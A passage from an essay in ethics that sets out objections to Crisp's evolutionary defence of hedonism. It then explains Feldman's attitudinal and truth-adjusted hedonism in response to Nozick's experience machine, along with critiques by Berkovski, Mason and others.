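In *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007), Guy Fletcher makes two objections to Crisp's use of evolution. First, he argues that Crisp does not explain why an evolutionary origin should discredit some beliefs and not others, such as our beliefs about mathematics. His second objection, which he thinks is more serious, is that evolution explains equally well why we value pleasure. Pleasure motivated our ancestors to eat, have children and learn about their surroundings, and those who valued it would have had an advantage. If an evolutionary explanation casts doubt on the value of accomplishment, it should cast equal doubt on the value of pleasure.

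The best reply for a hedonist is that we believe pleasure is good because we know what it is like, not merely because we find ourselves valuing it. Evolution explains why sugar gives us pleasure and mud doesn't, but enjoyment would have felt good whatever we had evolved to enjoy. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the harm in an undetected deception, because the deception makes no difference to anyone's experience. Rawlette takes this idea furthest in the essay *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, arguing that we directly observe the goodness of pleasant experiences and that they are good by definition.

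Crisp cannot easily go that far. In his 2016 paper, he says that an ascetic could recognise an experience as enjoyable and still find it worthless, and that explaining what pleasure is differs from judging its value. He could still say that pleasure's goodness is evident to anyone who reflects on it. Katz (2008) thinks neuroscience could support or undermine such confidence by showing whether our judgements about pleasure track something deep in our biology or a recently evolved habit of shared confabulation.

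But even if we know directly that pleasure is good, other things might be good too, as pluralists believe. To establish hedonism, Crisp still needs the evolutionary explanation to discredit the other candidates, and his later work makes this harder. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had argued that evolution discredits the principle that each person has reason to pursue their own good, but not the principle of impartial benevolence. Crisp replied that knowing where a belief came from need not make us doubt it if it is evident on reflection. If someone told him that he believes 7 + 5 = 12 because his hunter-gatherer ancestors had to share out food, he would go on believing it. Someone who has thought carefully about the two identical-feeling lives, and still finds it evident that the real one is better, can likewise go on believing that.

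A hedonist might answer that everyone agrees about arithmetic but not about the machine. De Lazari-Radek and Singer do treat agreement among careful thinkers as one sign that an intuition is reliable. But hedonism does badly by the same standard, because although most careful thinkers agree that pleasure is good for people, far fewer agree that nothing else is.

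## Feldman's hedonism in which truth can count

Silverstein and Crisp both hold that two lives are equally good if they feel the same, and they try to explain why we think otherwise. In *Pleasure and the good life*, Fred Feldman (2004) shows how a hedonist could agree that the real life is better. He argues that the pleasure that matters is an attitude towards something, rather than a sensation, so we can ask whether what a person takes pleasure in is true.

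### Pleasure as an attitude

Sensory pleasure is a feeling, such as the feeling of warm water on the skin. Attitudinal pleasure is being pleased that something is the case. Feldman compares it to belief, hope and fear, and thinks people can have it without any sensation. In one of his examples, someone under anaesthetic after a motorcycle crash has no sensation but is very pleased to have survived.

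Sensations still count, but only indirectly. A warm bath is good for people who are pleased to be feeling the warmth, and on Feldman's account their being pleased makes the warmth a sensory pleasure. This explains how sunbathing and solving a crossword can both be pleasures without feeling alike, whereas Crisp has to find a common feeling in them. Heathwood's encyclopedia entry *Hedonism* adds another argument for attitudinal theories. If pleasure were simply a feeling, a hedonist would have to say that having it improved the life of a creature that was completely indifferent to it.

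Feldman counts only intrinsic attitudinal pleasure, which is pleasure in something for its own sake. Suppose a commuter is pleased that the train is on time, but only because they will now hear a whole concert. A theory that counted both the pleasure in the train and the pleasure in the concert would count the same benefit twice.

The basic theory, Intrinsic Attitudinal Hedonism, measures each episode of this pleasure by its intensity and duration:

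amount of pleasure = intensity × duration

Each episode of pleasure is good for the person by that amount, and each episode of displeasure is bad by its own amount. The value of a life is the total pleasure minus the total displeasure.

This basic version doesn't answer Nozick. Suppose a novelist and a person in the machine are each delighted, to the same degree and for the same length of time, to have written a great novel. Only the novelist has written one, but people can be pleased about something false just as they can believe something false. The two lives contain the same amount of pleasure, so the theory ranks them equally.

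### Adding a weight for truth

Truth-adjusted hedonism changes one step. It multiplies the amount of pleasure by a weight, which is higher when the thing the person is pleased about is true:

value of an episode = amount of pleasure × weight

In *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, Berkovski (2012) gives true objects a weight of 1 in the rule, and false objects a weight above 0 but well below 1. The table uses illustrative weights of 1 and 0.1, and the example leaves out displeasure.

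| Life | Pleasure in truths | Pleasure in falsehoods | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real life | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Life in the machine | 10 | 90 | 19 |
| Wholly deceived life | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Wholly deceived life with ten times the pleasure | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

The first three lives contain the same amount of pleasure, but the real one is far better. Most people reach this verdict in an identical-lives comparison, and a hedonist who accepts the weights does not need to explain it away.

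Nozick's machine, however, promises bliss. A machine life with the same mix of true and false pleasures would match the real life at about 526 units of pleasure and be better with more. If false pleasures had a weight of 0.5, it would need only about 182. As long as false pleasures have some value, enough of them will outweigh any real life. This result is reasonable for anyone who would choose the machine over a prison cell, as most of De Brigard's students did, but someone who would refuse the machine however much pleasure it offered would have to give false pleasures a weight of zero. Kagan's deceived businessman would then have gained nothing from his joy in believing that his family loved him.

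The weight also depends on exactly what pleases the person. Berkovski imagines a cheesecake lover eating a dessert that looks and tastes like cheesecake but is made of chicken, which the diner can't stand. If the diner is pleased to be eating cheesecake, the pleasure has a false object and loses most of its value. If the diner is pleased to be experiencing that taste, the object is real and the pleasure keeps its full weight, even if a machine produced the taste.

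Under Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism, a person in a tank who enjoys the sensation of sunshine does as well as someone who enjoys the same sensation on a beach. The theory counts against the machine only to the extent that its users are pleased about things that are false, such as having written a novel or made a friend. It captures what is bad about being deceived, but Nozick's objection was broader. He thought that someone floating in a tank does nothing and is out of contact with reality, and this is just as true of a user who enjoys only sensations.

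The diner will probably feel disgusted on learning about the chicken, but Berkovski points out that this can't reduce the earlier pleasure, which is already over. The rule has to reduce the pleasure's contribution to well-being without changing the pleasure itself. It must do so even if nobody ever discovers the truth, since otherwise a lifelong deception wouldn't reduce its victim's well-being.

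On this theory, the novelist and the person in the machine can have exactly the same thoughts, feelings and attitudes and still differ in well-being because of a fact outside their minds. The theory is therefore incompatible with mental statism. Feldman accepts this consequence but claims that the theory is still hedonism, because everything that makes a life better is an episode of pleasure.

### Whether Feldman holds this view

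Feldman does not think that false pleasures are worth less, but he offers truth-adjusted hedonism to people who do. He suspects that they are judging the deceived life as observers who know the truth, when they should be imagining it from the inside. If the deception disturbs the person, the basic theory already counts the loss of pleasure, and if it doesn't, he sees nothing to adjust for. His own answer to Nozick is therefore closer to Crisp's than the truth-adjusted theory suggests.

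That answer will not persuade many critics. They think people can be badly off in ways they don't know about, in which case an observer who knows about the deception is better placed to judge. Insisting on the person's own point of view assumes that what the person doesn't notice can't matter, which is the point in dispute.

Feldman has more sympathy for a different adjustment, Desert-Adjusted Intrinsic Attitudinal Hedonism, which makes a pleasure worth more when its object deserves to be enjoyed. G. E. Moore had compared a drunkard's delight in smashing crockery with the pleasure of someone who fully appreciates *King Lear*. On this version, the second pleasure is better for the person even if both are equally intense. Readers disagree about whether Feldman adopts it for individual lives. Some say he favours it. Others think he keeps the basic theory for lives and adjusts for desert only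 when he compares whole worlds, where he asks whether the people themselves deserve their pleasures.

Adjusting for desert, unlike adjusting for truth, still leaves the novelist and the person in the machine equal. Feldman assumes that how much pleasure a thing deserves is the same in every possible situation, so writing a great novel is equally worthy of pleasure whether or not the person has written one.

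In his 2011 essay, *What we learn from the experience machine*, Feldman returns to Nozick's 1974 passage. He describes it as four paragraphs that look like a speculative digression from the book's main argument but have become perhaps its most widely discussed part. He also complains that the passage is not about well-being. This objection lets hedonists easily set that text aside, but they still need a reply to Nozick's 1989 version and to Lin's argument.

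### Is it still hedonism?

Mill held that intellectual pleasures are better than bodily ones of the same intensity and duration. Moore objected that this was inconsistent with hedonism, because if two pleasures are equal in amount and one is better, something other than pleasure must make it better. Berkovski applies the same objection to Feldman. On Feldman's view, a true pleasure is worth more than a false one even when the amount of pleasure is the same, so the extra value must come from its truth. Well-being then has two sources, and the theory is a form of pluralism. The choice of weights illustrates the problem, since nothing about pleasure itself could determine whether a false pleasure should count for half as much as a true one or a tenth as much.

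Feldman anticipated this charge. He replies that a theory is hedonist if all its basic bearers of value are "pure attributions" of pleasure or pain, each consisting only of someone being pleased or displeased about something to some degree. On his theory, truth affects only how much a pleasure is worth and is not itself a bearer of value.

An ordinary pluralist, who thinks that knowledge or achievement is good in itself, would normally add its value to that of pleasure. Feldman instead multiplies, so truth without pleasure is worth nothing. On his theory, Crisp's novelist, who wrote a great book out of duty and enjoyed none of it, gains nothing from her achievement, whereas many pluralists would say that she gains something.

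The difference does not fully answer the objection. Pleasure in something true seems to involve two facts, that a person is pleased and that the thing is true, and only the first is purely about pleasure. Feldman suggests, with what he calls "a certain amount of conceptual leeway", that we could treat the object as part of the pleasure. Berkovski replies that we could just as easily use the word "desk" for a desk together with the phone on it, but this would not show that the phone was part of the desk. Even if we accept the new definition, hedonism still doesn't explain why real objects make a pleasure more valuable.

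Berkovski also worries that almost any theory could pass as hedonism in this way. Aristotle argued at length against hedonism, but Berkovski finds a similar rule in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. It multiplies the intensity of a pleasure by the goodness of the activity, which is negative for bad activities, so a torturer's enjoyment makes things worse. If that counts as hedonism, the word is much less useful. Feldman sees this flexibility as a strength, and in his book he tries to show that some views usually thought to oppose hedonism are equivalent to forms of it. Heathwood leaves the question open in his entry, calling Feldman's adjusted theories "ostensible forms of hedonism" and citing doubts raised by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman.

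Whether truth-adjusted hedonism should be called hedonism matters less than whether it fits the reasons people have for being hedonists. Berkovski describes a man called Silvio, who develops cancer, has no symptoms and dies in a car accident without ever learning he was ill. The tumours made Silvio less healthy, but it is hard to believe they made his life go worse for him, and the obvious explanation is that they never affected how he felt. The idea that what never affects how we feel can't harm us is one of the most attractive ideas behind hedonism. But if Silvio was pleased to be free of cancer, truth-adjusted hedonism implies that the tumours lowered his well-being by making that pleasure false. A hedonist who accepts this has to give up that idea, and has little left with which to resist a pluralist who thinks truth or achievement matters too.

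### Pleasure without feeling

Other critics object to the attitude itself. Bramble argues that being pleased about something is not a pleasure. Mason (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, finds it implausible that pleasure need not feel like anything. If the attitude has no feel, two people's lives could feel exactly alike even though one person was much more pleased than the other. Even the basic theory, which does not take truth into account, would then imply that one life was better although neither person could feel the difference, which is an odd result for a hedonist.

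Mason also suggests that Feldman could remedy this by saying that taking pleasure in something has its own feel. Norcross (2007), in *Varieties of Hedonism in Feldman's Pleasure and the Good Life*, similarly suspects that the choice between sensory and attitudinal pleasure is a false dilemma, because there may be a kind of feel that is not purely sensory. Shur, in *What is Good for Spock?*, defends attitudinal hedonism and describes the attitude as a state of consciousness, like hope or fear, in contrast to sensory pleasures. Feldman's formula would still work with Mason's remedy, because an attitude with a feel can still have a true or false object.

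It is harder to fit all enjoyment into the form of being pleased that something is so. In an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a person out riding is pleased to be getting exercise but doesn't enjoy the ride. Feldman could reply that this pleasure is extrinsic if the rider values the exercise only for health. But a rider might be pleased, for its own sake, to be the sort of person who rides, and still not enjoy riding. Sumner doubted that infants and many animals could have such attitudes, because they lack the necessary concepts. Feldman disagreed and was sure that his dog Pippin had them.

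Moods are a problem for the truth-adjusted version. People can be cheerful without being cheerful about anything, and a pleasure with no object is neither true nor false, so the formula gives it no weight. Feldman could say that cheerful people are pleased to be feeling as they do. Their pleasure would have a true object and keep its full value, but the same would be true for someone kept in a good mood for life by a machine.
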